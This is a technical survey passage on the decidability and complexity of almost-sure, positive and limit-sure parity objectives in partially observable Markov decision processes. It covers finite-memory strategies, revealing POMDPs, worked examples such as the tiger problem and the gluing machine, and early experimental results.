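Another reduction starts directly from the value-1 problem and avoids complementing. Suppose a failed joint no longer jams the machine but only needs repair. If the agent waits one step longer each time, the expected number of failures is $1/2+1/4+1/8+\cdots=1$, so the machine fails only finitely often with probability one. Belly and colleagues analyse a game of this kind, where the agent wins if it succeeds infinitely often and fails only finitely often, which is a parity objective with three priorities. A coBüchi objective can only limit the failures, so an agent could satisfy it by never committing.

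The remedy is to penalise idleness as well. Before the start, a hidden fair coin decides which of two tests the system runs:

- The failure test runs the repeated gamble for a given probabilistic automaton on finite words. A successful commitment leads to the initial state, and a failed one leads to a bad state that otherwise behaves like the initial state.
- The idleness test begins asleep. With every action other than a commitment, it wakes with probability one half. Once awake it is in a bad state, and it stays there until the next commitment, which takes it to a good state forever.

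The idleness test adapts a two-state automaton from *Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words* (Baier, Bertrand and Größer, 2009). The automaton accepts exactly the words in which a certain letter occurs only finitely often. If the agent stops committing at some point, the test may still be asleep, in which case it later wakes and stays in the bad state forever. If the agent commits infinitely often, every stay in the bad state ends.

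The agent doesn't know which test is running, so to win almost surely, its strategy must pass each test with probability one. This means committing infinitely often and failing only finitely often. If the given automaton has value 1, the agent can do this by playing words whose failure probabilities are at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the value is $v<1$, every commitment fails with probability at least $1-v$, whatever happened before, so an agent that commits infinitely often also fails infinitely often with probability one. The agent can therefore satisfy the coBüchi objective almost surely exactly when the value is 1, which no algorithm can decide.

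### Randomised strategies do not help

In 2009 Chatterjee and colleagues noted that the proof by Baier and colleagues covered only deterministic strategies. They credited Gimbert with extending it to randomised ones in a report from the same year.

The extension works because a randomised strategy is a random mixture of deterministic ones, so its probability of success is the average of theirs. If that average is positive, at least one deterministic strategy succeeds with positive probability, and if it is 1, almost all of them succeed with probability 1. The same argument applies when the agent receives observations, since a deterministic strategy can still react to them.

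### How far from decidable

Some undecidable questions have a procedure that confirms the answer whenever it is "yes". For example, one can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. If the program never halts, the procedure never gives an answer.

For the value-1 problem, even this is impossible. The value is 1 if

$$\text{for every } k \text{ there is a word } w \text{ with acceptance probability above } 1-\tfrac{1}{k}.$$

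For a single $k$, a program can try all words until it finds one that works. To confirm that the value is 1, it would have to succeed for infinitely many $k$. To confirm that the value is below 1, it would have to show for some $k$ that no word works, which requires checking infinitely many words.

Logicians classify such statements by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate. A problem belongs to the class $\Sigma^0_1$ if the answer is "yes" exactly when a statement of the form "there is a number that passes a computable test" is true, as in the halting problem. For $\Sigma^0_2$, the form is "there is a number $x$ such that, for every number $y$, the pair $(x, y)$ passes a computable test". Chadha and colleagues proved that the emptiness and universality problems for probabilistic Büchi automata with rational transition probabilities are both $\Sigma^0_2$-complete, meaning they belong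 to this class and are as hard as anything in it. Deciding whether a given Turing machine halts on only finitely many inputs is also $\Sigma^0_2$-complete.

Here a "yes" means that no strategy achieves the Büchi objective with positive probability, or that none achieves the coBüchi objective almost surely, so the questions of whether a strategy exists are the complements of these problems. (Fijalkow lists the value-1 problem itself as $\Sigma^0_2$-complete, but this is right only for the version that asks whether the value is *below* 1.) A program with a perfect solver for the halting problem could confirm every case in which no strategy exists, by checking one margin after another until it found one that no word achieves, but it could not confirm every case in which a strategy does exist.

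Chadha and colleagues note that this degree of undecidability is mild for automata on infinite words, where undecidable problems usually lie beyond any finite number of alternations. Their upper bound is for automata, which correspond to POMDPs without observations. The hardness result carries over to general POMDPs because these automata are a special case.

The same paper shows that if the automaton must visit its accepting states infinitely often with probability one, instead of with positive probability, the emptiness problem is only PSPACE-complete. Baier and colleagues had conjectured in 2008 that it was EXPTIME-hard. But under the same probability-one condition, deciding whether one automaton accepts every word that another accepts is again $\Sigma^0_2$-complete.

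### Restrictions that stop the gamble

The undecidability proofs need a system that can restart a gamble infinitely often, and words whose success depends on how fast different probabilities shrink. Restricting either feature can make the questions decidable.

Chadha and colleagues restrict how a run can return to earlier states. In their hierarchical automata, every state has a level. For each state and letter, at most one possible successor is on the same level, and all others are higher. A run can therefore take a random step to a higher level only finitely often, and afterwards it moves deterministically. The gluing machine breaks this rule. It can go from fresh to wet to set and back to fresh, so all three states would have to share a level, but wet glue can either stay wet or set, which gives the wet state two successors on that level. For hierarchical automata, deciding positive Büchi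 takes only the resources of a graph search (it is NLOGSPACE-complete). However, these automata accept only sets of words that ordinary Büchi automata also accept.

Fijalkow and colleagues restrict how the probabilities shrink. For their "leaktight" automata on finite words, the value-1 problem is PSPACE-complete, and checking whether an automaton is leaktight can be done in polynomial space. Their algorithm builds a finite algebraic structure that records which states a word can connect and what happens in the limit as the agent repeats a word more and more times. In his 2014 survey, Fijalkow reports that the leaktight class contains all the other classes for which the value-1 problem was then known to be decidable. A longer version, *Deciding the value 1 problem for probabilistic leaktight automata* (2015), extends the method to infinite words by reducing the value-1 problem for parity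 objectives to two value-1 problems on finite words.

For POMDPs with observations, the questions become decidable if the agent may use only finite memory. The coBüchi question also becomes decidable if the system reveals its state infinitely often with probability one.

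## Parity objectives when the strategy has finite memory

In the gluing problem, every agent with finite memory eventually jams the machine, and the undecidability proofs all rely on agents that lengthen their words forever. In *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with omega-Regular Objectives*, Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) showed that almost-sure and positive winning are both decidable for every parity objective if only finite-memory strategies are allowed. Under this restriction, all four undecidable entries in the table of objectives become EXPTIME-complete.

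### Six states that are always possible

Earlier decidability proofs for almost-sure winning had shown that the agent needs to remember only its belief support. The 2013 paper gives an example in which this is not enough. From the start, the system moves to one of six states with equal probability: two on the left (L1 and L2), two on the right (R1 and R2) and two bad ones (B1 and B2). All six give the same observation, and the agent has two actions, $a$ and $b$:

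| State | After $a$ | After $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | L2 | B1 |
| L2 | B2 | L1 |
| R1 | B1 | R2 |
| R2 | R1 | B2 |
| B1 | L1 or R1, half the time each | The same |
| B2 | L2 or R2, half the time each | The same |

The coBüchi objective requires the agent to visit B1 and B2 only finitely often. Either action can lead to any of the six states, so the support is always the full set. An agent that uses only the support can therefore do no better than play $a$ with some fixed probability. Whatever that probability is, the system spends between a third and two fifths of its time in bad states in the long run.

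An agent that alternates between $a$ and $b$ wins almost surely. If the system is in L1 when $a$ is due, it moves to L2, then $b$ takes it back to L1, and this cycle repeats forever. The same happens on the right side if the system is in R2 when $a$ is due. Otherwise, the system passes through a bad state, and after each such visit it enters one of these cycles with probability one half. On average it visits bad states 4/3 times in total. Beyond its support, the agent has to remember only which action comes next.

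The support is still not enough when the agent can see its failures. In a second version, B1 and B2 also lead with probability one third to an alarm state, which has its own observation. The agent must set off the alarm only finitely often. Between alarms, the support is still the full set of six states. If the alarm is permanent, an agent that alternates has a two-in-three chance of never setting it off, while one that relies only on the support sets it off almost surely. The support is therefore not enough for positive winning either.

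### The Markov chain of a finite-memory strategy

Once the agent's strategy is fixed, nobody has any choices left to make. The pair $(s,m)$ of the system's state and the agent's memory value changes at random, and the next pair depends only on the current one. Such a process is a Markov chain. If the strategy plays action $a$ at memory value $m$ with probability $\sigma(a \mid m)$, and then updates its memory to $m'$ with probability $\mu(m' \mid m,o,a)$ after observation $o$, the chain moves from $(s,m)$ to $(s',m')$ with probability

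$$\sum_{a}\sigma(a\mid m)\,T(s,a,s')\,\mu(m'\mid m,o(s'),a),$$

where $o(s')$ is the observation that state $s'$ gives.

A recurrent class is a set of pairs that the chain cannot leave and in which it can get from any pair to any other. With probability one, a finite chain enters a recurrent class and then visits every pair in it infinitely often. The largest priority that occurs infinitely often is therefore the largest in the class. A finite-memory strategy wins almost surely if this priority is even in every recurrent class that the chain can reach, and positively if it is even in at least one of them.

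For the alternating agent, the chain has two recurrent classes. One consists of L1 with $a$ due and L2 with $b$ due, and the other consists of R2 with $a$ due and R1 with $b$ due. Neither contains a bad state. This analysis no longer works with unbounded memory, because the chain can be infinite. For example, an agent that waits longer for each joint never returns to the same pair.

### What the agent has to remember

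A finite-memory strategy may use far more memory than it needs. Suppose the agent in the example counts its steps modulo 1,000 and plays $a$ at even counts and $b$ at odd ones. It uses 1,000 memory values but needs only two, to track whether the count is even or odd.

To find the redundant ones, Chatterjee and colleagues record, for each state $s$ and memory value $m$, whether $s$ is settled and which sets of priorities the system can end up visiting forever from $(s,m)$. A state $s$ is settled at $m$ if the pair $(s,m)$ belongs to a recurrent class. In the example, L1 and R2 are settled at even counts, and L2 and R1 at odd counts. The only set of priorities the system can end up visiting forever is {0}, where 0 is the priority of the good states.

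The proof merges all memory values that have the same records. The new strategy remembers the current support and the two records. At each merged value, it picks at random among all actions the old strategy might have played at any of the original values, and it picks its next record in a similar way. The 500 even counts merge into one value, and so do the 500 odd counts.

Merging can produce sequences of actions that the old strategy never played, so it isn't obvious that the new strategy still wins. The argument that it does runs as follows:

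1. Whatever state and records the old chain could reach, the new chain can reach too, because the new strategy plays every action that the old one did.
2. If a state is settled, all its possible successors are settled, because a chain cannot leave a recurrent class. This holds for each of the merged memory values, so mixing their actions does no harm.
3. A settled state has exactly one possible final set, and from then on the system sees only priorities in that set.
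4. The new chain can reach a settled state from anywhere. Because the chain is finite, it does so with probability one, and afterwards it can still reach every priority in the final set.

The old and new strategies therefore have the same possible final sets. If the old one wins almost surely or positively, so does the new one.

It remains to count the memory values. With $n$ states and $d$ priorities there are $2^n$ sets that could be the support, $2^n$ ways to mark states as settled, and $2^{2^d}$ possible collections of final sets for each state. This gives at most

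$$2^{n}\cdot 2^{n}\cdot\left(2^{2^d}\right)^{n}$$

values. Büchi and coBüchi objectives have two priorities, so the bound is $2^{6n}$. For the example, which has seven states including the start, this is about 4.4 trillion. The bound covers the worst case, and some exponential bound is unavoidable, because the loops of prime length already need exponentially many memory values for safety and reachability.

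### Turning parity into coBüchi

For parity objectives with many priorities the count above is doubly exponential in $d$. The authors avoid this by first translating the parity objective into a coBüchi objective on a somewhat larger POMDP. (They require the smallest priority to be even, so the construction appears here in reverse.)

Take the warehouse robot, with priority 2 for a delivery, 3 for blocking the fire exit and 1 for everything else. The new POMDP contains two copies of the warehouse that look the same to the agent, plus one permanent good state. The system starts in the delivery copy:

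- In the delivery copy, the states with priority 1 are bad. After each delivery, the system moves to the permanent good state with probability one half. After each time the robot blocks the exit, it moves to the exit copy with probability one half.
- In the exit copy, only the states where the robot blocks the exit are bad, and the system stays in this copy forever.

If the robot keeps delivering forever and blocks the exit only finitely often, the system ends up either in the permanent good state or in the exit copy, where it visits bad states only finitely often. If the robot stops delivering without blocking the exit again, the system may still be in the delivery copy, where it then visits bad states forever. If the robot keeps blocking the exit, the system has a positive chance of moving to the exit copy and visiting bad states there forever. So a strategy almost surely meets the coBüchi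 objective if and only if it almost surely meets the original parity objective.

With more priorities, each pair $2j-1$ and $2j$ gets its own copy. In that copy the states with priority $2j-1$ are bad, priority $2j$ can lead to the permanent good state, and any larger priority can lead to the next copy. A POMDP with $n$ states and $d$ priorities becomes one with about $dn/2$ states, and the coBüchi bound for that size is

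$$2^{3dn}.$$

For ten states and six priorities this is $2^{180}$, compared with $2^{660}$ from the direct count.

For positive winning, a similar translation produces a Büchi objective. At the start, the system picks one even priority at random, hidden from the agent, and the states with that priority become the targets. Every visit to a higher priority then carries a risk of permanent failure. If the agent has a positive chance of meeting the parity objective, there is also a positive chance that the system picks the right priority and no such failure occurs.

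### Searching for a strategy

The algorithm makes the memory part of the model and lets the agent choose what to record as it goes. Trying every strategy within the memory bound would also work, but it would take doubly exponential time.

For a coBüchi objective, each position in the search consists of a support $B$ and a set $R \subseteq B$ of states that the agent claims are settled. The agent sees $B$ and $R$ but not the system's state. At each step it picks an action, receives an observation and names its next set $R'$. This set may contain only good states, and it must contain every state that fits the observation and that the system could have reached from $R$. If the agent breaks either rule, it loses permanently.

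The algorithm then applies two procedures already used for simpler objectives:

1. It runs the safety algorithm to delete the positions from which the agent cannot keep to the rules forever.
2. On the remaining positions, it runs the reachability algorithm to find those from which the system almost surely reaches a state in $R$.

Once the system's state is in $R$, the rules guarantee that it never visits a bad state again. The agent doesn't have to know when this happens. In the six-state example, the agent can claim {L1, R2} whenever $a$ is the next action and {L2, R1} whenever $b$ is. It cannot claim {L1, L2}, because $a$ would lead from L2 to a bad state and $b$ would lead from L1 to one.

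Each position already contains the support, so neither procedure rebuilds sets of possible states, and both take polynomial time in the size of the new model. For parity objectives the total time is exponential, $2^{O(nd)}$. No general method avoids exponential time, because the almost-sure problems for reachability and safety are EXPTIME-hard and finite memory is always enough for them. Sumit Nain and Moshe Vardi independently found a doubly exponential algorithm for finite-memory strategies in a class of games with partial observation on one side.

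### Early tests on robot tasks

*Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) describes a Java implementation of the algorithm, tested on models from the planning literature, and calls it the first practical approach to the problem. Users can state a task in linear temporal logic, for example "visit A and D infinitely often, and B and C only finitely often". A standard translation turns the formula into an automaton that tracks the robot's progress, and the program combines this automaton with the POMDP.

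Two shortcuts made the tests possible. The program keeps records only for states in the current support, since the system cannot be in any other state. It also drops the record of final sets, because a strategy that wins almost surely for coBüchi can end only in recurrent classes without bad states. The program therefore tracks only a support and a set of settled states within it. Six states that share an observation give $3^6-1=728$ such combinations, far fewer than the trillions allowed by the general bound. The running time is exponential in the size of the largest reachable support rather than in the number of states.

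The tests ran on a computer with a 2 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory. A selection of the results:

| Model and task | States | States after translation to coBüchi | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle, small | 11 | 23 | 0.07 |
| Space shuttle, large | 15 | 31 | 1.01 |
| Large cheese maze, easy | 23 | 47 | 0.22 |
| Large cheese maze, hard | 23 | 47 | 6.63 |
| Grid, 8 × 8 | 129 | 259 | 5.89 |
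| RockSample, three rocks | 3,921 | 3,921 | 14.98 |
| Hallway 2, recurrence and avoidance | 276 | 553 | 20.02 |
| Maze A, recurrence | 267 | 268 | 33.57 |
| Maze A, recurrence and avoidance | 263 | 527 | 608.25 |
| Maze B, recurrence and avoidance | 258 | 517 | 668.17 |

The shuttle must deliver supplies to two space stations in turn, forever, and bump into them only finitely often. This is the same objective as the warehouse robot's, and the translation again makes two copies of the states and adds one, which turns 11 states into 23. In RockSample, a rover on a 4 × 4 map must find rocks that replenish its fuel. In the hallways and mazes, "recurrence" means visiting two marked areas infinitely often, and "avoidance" adds two more areas that the robot may visit only finitely often.

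The number of states is a poor predictor of the running time. RockSample is the largest model, but the rover knows where it is and is unsure only which of the three rocks are good, so it has at most eight possibilities to consider. Maze B is about an eighth of the size but takes more than 40 times as long, because the robot starts at a random location and senses only the marked areas. The two versions of the cheese maze have the same number of states and differ only in how uncertain the agent is about its position after each restart, but the hard one takes 30 times as long. Adding avoidance to Maze A multiplies the time by 18, probably because the robot cannot tell the two copies apart and its belief supports grow.

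Chatterjee and colleagues report that the program solved none of the examples without the shortcuts, so the tests include no baseline. They expect the program to be inefficient when the supports are large. Their table lists sizes and times but not how much memory the resulting controllers need, which matters to anyone building one.

These are early results. The 2016 journal version of the theoretical paper by Chatterjee and colleagues also includes heuristics and an implementation. Later tools for almost-sure reachability use SAT solvers and symbolic representations instead of listing every position. For temporal-logic tasks, the planner by Zhou and colleagues ran on a model about 11 times as large as the largest model here, but unlike the 2013 algorithm, it cannot prove that no strategy exists.

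### The argument from finite controllers

Chatterjee and colleagues argue that a controller must have finitely many states to be implementable, so the practical question is whether a finite-memory strategy exists. If they are right, the undecidability of the general problem has little practical effect.

The argument holds as a claim about existence. A device with $k$ bits of storage has at most $2^k$ memory values, so if no finite-memory strategy wins, no device of any size can win. The restriction to finite memory also makes the answers robust to errors in the probabilities. As the robotics study points out, a fixed finite-memory strategy produces a finite Markov chain, whose recurrent classes depend only on which moves are possible. For unrestricted strategies, the answer can change with the probabilities, as it does in the repeated gamble based on a race. With finite memory, the answer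 for that gamble is "no" at both 0.5 and 0.51.

A finite-memory strategy may still be too large to build. For 1,000 states and four priorities, the bound is $2^{12{,}000}$ memory values. The current value fits into 1.5 kilobytes, but the table that lists what to do at each value could have $2^{12{,}000}$ rows. Sometimes a short program can replace the table, as with the prime loops, but the algorithm doesn't search for one. Deciding whether a controller of a given small size exists is a separate problem, which SAT solvers can tackle.

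A negative answer is also easy to misread. For the gluing machine, the algorithm correctly reports that no finite-memory strategy has a positive chance of gluing joints forever. Yet the plan with logarithmically growing waits almost always succeeds, and a 64-bit counter is enough to follow it for the first $1.8\times10^{19}$ joints, which would take more than 580 billion years at one joint per second. The agent is classed as a failure only because of what happens after that. The argument from finite controllers accounts for the limited memory of real hardware but still assumes that the hardware runs forever, so it can lead engineers to reject a design that would work for as long as anyone needs it.

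The same caution applies when the strategy is an opponent's, such as a scheduler that tries to keep a process waiting forever. A negative answer from the finite-memory algorithm rules out only schedulers with finite memory. A scheduler that keeps an unbounded count might still have a positive chance of making the process wait forever, and a real scheduler with a large counter could imitate it for a very long time.

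Limit-sure and quantitative questions remain undecidable when strategies are restricted to finite memory. The undecidability proofs use probabilistic automata on finite words. An agent can play any finite word with finite memory, using one memory value per letter, so the restriction excludes none of the strategies on which the proofs rely. The words can be arbitrarily long, and no algorithm can compute in advance how much memory a given probability of success will require. For example, no algorithm can decide in general whether some finite-memory controller succeeds with probability at least 0.999.

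## POMDPs that sometimes reveal their state

Limiting the agent to finite memory makes parity objectives decidable but excludes some strategies that work. Belly and colleagues allow every strategy and restrict the POMDP instead. In their models, the agent keeps finding out exactly which state the system is in, so its uncertainty can't build up forever.

The main example is a tiger problem with one extra kind of report. Listening indicates the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.80 and incorrectly with probability 0.15. With probability 0.05, it gives a sure report, which looks different from the others and is always correct. An agent that listens until it gets a sure report and then opens the other door escapes with probability one, which no strategy achieves in the ordinary tiger problem.

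This agent listens 20 times on average, and about one game in 170 takes more than 100 listens. If it also opened a door once one side had eight more ordinary reports than the other, it would listen only about nine times on average. But it would no longer win almost surely, because it would have a nonzero chance, less than one in a million, of meeting the tiger.

### Weak and strong revelation

A revelation is a moment at which the belief support contains a single state. Belly and colleagues define two conditions:

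- A POMDP is weakly revealing if infinitely many revelations occur with probability one, whatever strategy the agent uses.
- A POMDP is strongly revealing if every possible move from one state to another can come with a signal that only the new state produces.

Strong revelation implies weak revelation. The tiger problem with sure reports satisfies both conditions, but the ordinary tiger problem satisfies neither, because an agent that listens forever never becomes certain. A system that visibly restarts at random infinitely often is weakly revealing, even if no observation between restarts identifies its state.

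The words "whatever strategy" exclude POMDPs in which the agent can avoid learning the state. For example, a POMDP is not weakly revealing if only a "look" action shows the agent the state, because the agent might never look.

A program can check strong revelation in polynomial time by examining each transition. Checking weak revelation is EXPTIME-complete. Weak revelation fails exactly when the agent can reach a known state from which some strategy gives it a positive chance of never again being certain of the current state. Belly and colleagues search for such a state with the same game on pairs of supports that they use for other objectives about what the agent knows.

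Revelations can be extremely rare. In one of their examples, the agent has no choices, and the set of states it could be in behaves like a binary counter. The right signal lowers the counter by one, a signal that is too high resets it to its maximum, and the agent knows the state only when the counter is at zero. With 22 states, the first revelation takes at least 1,048,575 steps.

### Giving each support a priority

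Using the belief-support MDP for a parity objective requires giving each support a priority. Belly and colleagues use the largest priority of any state in the support. In general, neither the largest nor the smallest priority gives correct answers.

The two-state chain shows why. Its support soon becomes {start, target} and never changes again, so the label of this support decides the answer in the belief-support MDP. But the system actually ends up in the target without the agent ever learning this, so only the target's priority matters.

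| Priority of start | Priority of target | Does the agent win? | Largest-priority label | Smallest-priority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | No | 2 (wrong) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 2 | 1 (wrong) |

Each rule is unsound, because it accepts an objective that the agent can't meet, and incomplete, because it rejects one that the agent does meet. If the system sometimes reveals its state, the agent eventually learns that it is in the target. The support then stays at {target}, and both rules give the right answer in all four rows.

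For weakly revealing POMDPs, Belly and colleagues prove that the largest-priority rule is sound for every parity objective. If some strategy wins almost surely in the belief-support MDP, then so does one that depends only on the current support, because this MDP is finite and fully observed. The agent in the POMDP can follow this strategy too.

When the system reveals that it is in state $q$, the belief assigns probability 1 to $q$, so the support $\{q\}$ contains the same information as the belief. What can happen next then has the same probability as at every earlier revelation of $q$. There are only finitely many states, so the system reveals at least one of them infinitely often. Anything that has a positive chance of happening after such a revelation has the same chance each time, so with probability one it happens infinitely often. This includes visits to the state with the largest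 priority among the supports that the agent can still reach, and that priority is even because the strategy wins in the belief-support MDP.

### A claim about coBüchi objectives that fails

Belly and colleagues also state that the largest-priority rule is sound for coBüchi objectives in every POMDP, revealing or not. They reason that a support gets priority 1 if any of its states is bad. A strategy that wins in the belief-support MDP must therefore eventually stay in supports with no bad state, and an agent that copies it should eventually stop visiting bad states.

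The machine with the new bearing becomes a counterexample if we treat it as a test rig meant to break bearings, so that the broken state is good and every period with an unbroken bearing is bad. In the belief-support MDP, {sound, cracked} leads to {broken} with probability 1/2 in each period, so the rig succeeds almost surely. But in the POMDP a sound bearing never breaks, so the rig succeeds with probability 1/2.

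The argument shows that the agent is safe once it reaches the right supports, but not that it reaches them with probability one. In an example in the appendix of the same paper, the belief-support MDP reaches a support almost surely but the POMDP does not. Without revelation, a "yes" answer for the belief-support MDP therefore guarantees only a positive chance of meeting a coBüchi objective in the POMDP. The results for revealing POMDPs don't depend on the faulty claim, because their soundness proof uses revelations to show that the agent reaches the right supports.

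### Weak revelation works for priorities 0 to 2

If the priorities are 0, 1 and 2, the belief-support MDP is also complete for weakly revealing POMDPs. Suppose a strategy wins almost surely, and let $q$ be a state that it has a positive chance of revealing infinitely often. There are two cases:

- From $q$, the agent can avoid priority 1 forever. Almost-sure safety depends only on supports, so it can do the same in the belief-support MDP, where every label is then 0 or 2.
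- From $q$, it can't. Limit-sure and almost-sure safety coincide, so every return to $q$ brings at least some fixed risk of priority 1. If the agent returns infinitely often, it sees priority 1 infinitely often, so it can win only by seeing priority 2 infinitely often too. The belief-support MDP can then keep returning to a support with label 2, and no label is larger.

The belief-support MDP has exponentially many states, and finding an almost-sure strategy in a fully observed MDP takes polynomial time. The problem is therefore in EXPTIME, and Belly and colleagues show that it is EXPTIME-complete for Büchi and coBüchi objectives. For coBüchi objectives, the almost-sure question is undecidable in general but becomes decidable in these POMDPs. Exponential memory is always enough for a winning strategy, and some POMDPs require it.

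With priorities 1, 2 and 3, a support can mix states of priority 2 and 3, and the argument no longer works. A repairable version of the gluing machine is an example. At each step while the agent waits, the power cuts out with probability one half. The agent notices and has to restart the joint with fresh glue. After a release, the joint has either held (priority 2) or failed (priority 3), but the agent can't tell which. The agent then sees the next joint begin. All other states have priority 1. The machine is weakly revealing because the agent always knows when the glue is fresh.

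Any released joint may have failed, so every support that follows a release has label 3, and all other supports have label 1. The belief-support MDP therefore has no winning strategy. But the agent can win almost surely if it releases joint $n$ only after $n$ uninterrupted steps of waiting. The failure probabilities then have a finite sum, so only finitely many joints fail. The average wait is 2,046 steps for the tenth joint and more than two million for the twentieth.

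Belly and colleagues replace the glue with an arbitrary probabilistic automaton on finite words and keep the visible restarts. The agent can then win almost surely if and only if the automaton has value 1, so the problem is undecidable. The same holds for positive winning. Although restarts occur infinitely often, the agent can wait for a stretch of any length without one, during which it is as uncertain as in an ordinary POMDP.

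### Strong revelation works for every parity objective

If the gluing machine were strongly revealing, the agent would sometimes get a signal when the glue set. The agent could wait for that signal before each release and never spoil a joint. Belly and colleagues show that a similar approach works for every parity objective.

Their proof starts from any strategy that wins almost surely. In the long run, the system stays in some set of states that it keeps revisiting, and the largest priority in that set is even. Let $t$ be a state with this priority. In the belief-support MDP, the agent proceeds as follows:

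1. From a known state in the set, it follows a path to $t$ and hopes that every step reveals the next state on the path.
2. If a step turns out differently, it plays so that its support stays inside the set until the next revelation, and then tries again.

The agent can always stay inside the set. Otherwise each attempt would leave it with at least some fixed probability, and the original strategy could not have remained there. The agent therefore returns to the support $\{t\}$ infinitely often, and no other support it meets has a larger label.

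So under strong revelation the belief-support MDP gives the right answer for all parity objectives, and the almost-sure problem is EXPTIME-complete. To show hardness, Belly and colleagues start from an ordinary POMDP with a safety objective. They change it so that each step follows the original dynamics, reveals the new state, or visibly resets the system to the start, with probability one third each. If the agent can avoid bad states in the original POMDP, it can also avoid them in the new one by restarting its strategy after each reset. If it can't, the run still contains infinitely many long stretches without a reset or a revelation. Each stretch has at least a fixed probability of reaching a bad state, so the agent visits bad states infinitely often and fails the coBüchi objective.

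The result doesn't extend to games. If an opponent also chooses actions, almost-sure coBüchi is undecidable even under strong revelation.

### A comparison with reinforcement learning

Belly and colleagues compared their algorithm with three standard reinforcement-learning methods (A2C, DQN and PPO) on the tiger problem with sure reports. Each agent received the current belief support as input, which is all an optimal strategy needs here. The agents trained for 10,000 steps with the default settings of a popular software library, a reward of 100 for a good event and a penalty of 1 for a bad one.

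Belly and colleagues ran 500 simulations of 500 steps each. At every step they recorded how long ago the last bad event had occurred, if no good event had made up for it since. None of the three methods matched the exact algorithm, even after what the researchers describe as moderate effort to tune the rewards and settings.

This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Before the game ends, the correct strategy has only three rules: listen if the tiger could be on either side, open the right door if the agent knows the tiger is on the left, and open the left door if it knows the tiger is on the right. The rewards probably favour this strategy. Even if a reward loses 1% of its value with each listen, an agent that waits for a sure report keeps about 83% of it on average, whereas opening a door at once succeeds only half the time. The training was probably too short, because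 PPO by default collects 2,048 steps before it updates its strategy, so 10,000 steps allow only about five rounds of updates.

The exact algorithm also receives the full model, while the learning agents must learn how the game works. *Partially Observable MDPs* (Pérez and Vandenhove, 2026) refers to published code for the comparison and to other researchers' benchmark models, but the published plot covers only the tiger problem and doesn't show how either approach would perform on a POMDP whose belief-support MDP is too large to build.

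### Proving that no strategy wins

Strong revelation can also help with POMDPs that are not revealing. Adding a small chance at each step that an extra signal tells the agent the new state makes any POMDP strongly revealing, so an algorithm can decide whether some strategy wins almost surely in the modified POMDP. If none does, none does in the original either, because a strategy that wins in the original would also win in the modified POMDP if the agent ignored the extra signals. The size of the added probability does not affect the answer, as long as it is positive.

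A faster test analyzes the POMDP as a fully observed MDP, with the state revealed at every step. Belly and colleagues suggest running this test first, since it takes polynomial time, and running the exponential test only if the answer is "yes". A "no" from either test is conclusive.

One example is essentially a tiger problem in which the agent must open a door at once. The agent escapes if it always sees the state, so the polynomial test does not detect a problem. When it sees the state only sometimes, it has a positive chance of having to guess, so the exponential test proves that no strategy wins almost surely.

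The exponential test can't detect that no strategy wins in the ordinary tiger problem, where the agent can listen as often as it likes. With the extra signals, the agent can wait until it learns where the tiger is, so the test returns "yes". The method therefore detects unwinnable tasks when the agent is forced to act before it is certain, but not when it can wait forever without becoming certain. Almost-sure reachability is decidable anyway, so the tiger problem doesn't require this method, but it is useful for coBüchi and more general parity objectives.

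The method can be combined with the algorithm for finite-memory strategies. If that algorithm finds that a finite-memory strategy wins, the POMDP has a winning strategy, and if the revealing version has no winning strategy, neither does the original. Some POMDPs are not resolved by either test. In the repairable gluing machine, for example, no finite-memory strategy wins, but the agent could win with the extra signals. No further test could settle all such cases, because the problem is undecidable.

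### Limit-sure winning and the best probability

In the ordinary tiger problem, limit-sure winning depends on whether listening is more than 50% accurate. Asadi and colleagues proved in 2025 that in strongly revealing POMDPs, limit-sure and almost-sure winning coincide for every parity objective. Both questions are therefore EXPTIME-complete, and the answers depend only on which transitions and signals are possible, not on their probabilities.

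They also show that an optimal strategy always exists and that an algorithm can approximate its success probability to any precision in exponential time. Suppose that in the tiger problem with sure reports, each listen carries a 1% chance that the tiger kills the agent. Almost-sure escape is then impossible. The best strategy opens a door after a sure report or once the ordinary reports for one side outnumber those for the other by three, and it succeeds with probability about 0.957. An agent that always waits for a sure report escapes with probability about 0.83.

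The proof shows that the best probability of meeting the parity objective equals the best probability of ever *knowing* that the system is in a state from which the agent can win almost surely. In the example, the agent gains this knowledge from a sure report or a successful escape. An agent that picks at random among the actions that preserve its best chance eventually either gains this knowledge or knows that it has lost. A long enough finite horizon therefore gives a good approximation of the best probability.

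Belly and colleagues note that limit-sure reachability remains undecidable for weakly revealing POMDPs. No algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching the target for all of these POMDPs either. The undecidability proof for the value-1 problem uses automata whose value is either 1 or at most one half, so even a rough approximation would distinguish the two cases and decide an undecidable problem.

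Strong revelation also makes it possible to approximate the best long-run average reward per step, which no algorithm can do for POMDPs in general. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, show that the problem is EXPTIME-complete under strong revelation. It remains EXPTIME-hard for any fixed error below one half when rewards lie between 0 and 1. They prove this hardness by converting a given POMDP into one whose best average is 1 if the agent can stay safe in the original and 0 if it can't.

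### Hidden facts that never change

Other decidable classes allow the agent to remain uncertain forever but restrict how new uncertainty can arise. In a multi-environment MDP, the agent sees the current state but doesn't know which of several MDPs it is in. The ordinary tiger problem is an example. It has one environment for each side the tiger could be on, and the visible state includes the latest report.

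The environment never changes, so the set of environments that fit the agent's observations can only shrink, which makes the problem easier. Marck van der Vegt, Nils Jansen and Sebastian Junges proved in 2023 that almost-sure reachability is PSPACE-complete for these models, while it is EXPTIME-complete for general POMDPs.

*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies a larger class. In a posterior-deterministic POMDP, the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. Transitions can still be random, but once an agent knows the state, it always will, and its belief support never grows. The class includes multi-environment MDPs if the agent knows how likely each environment is.

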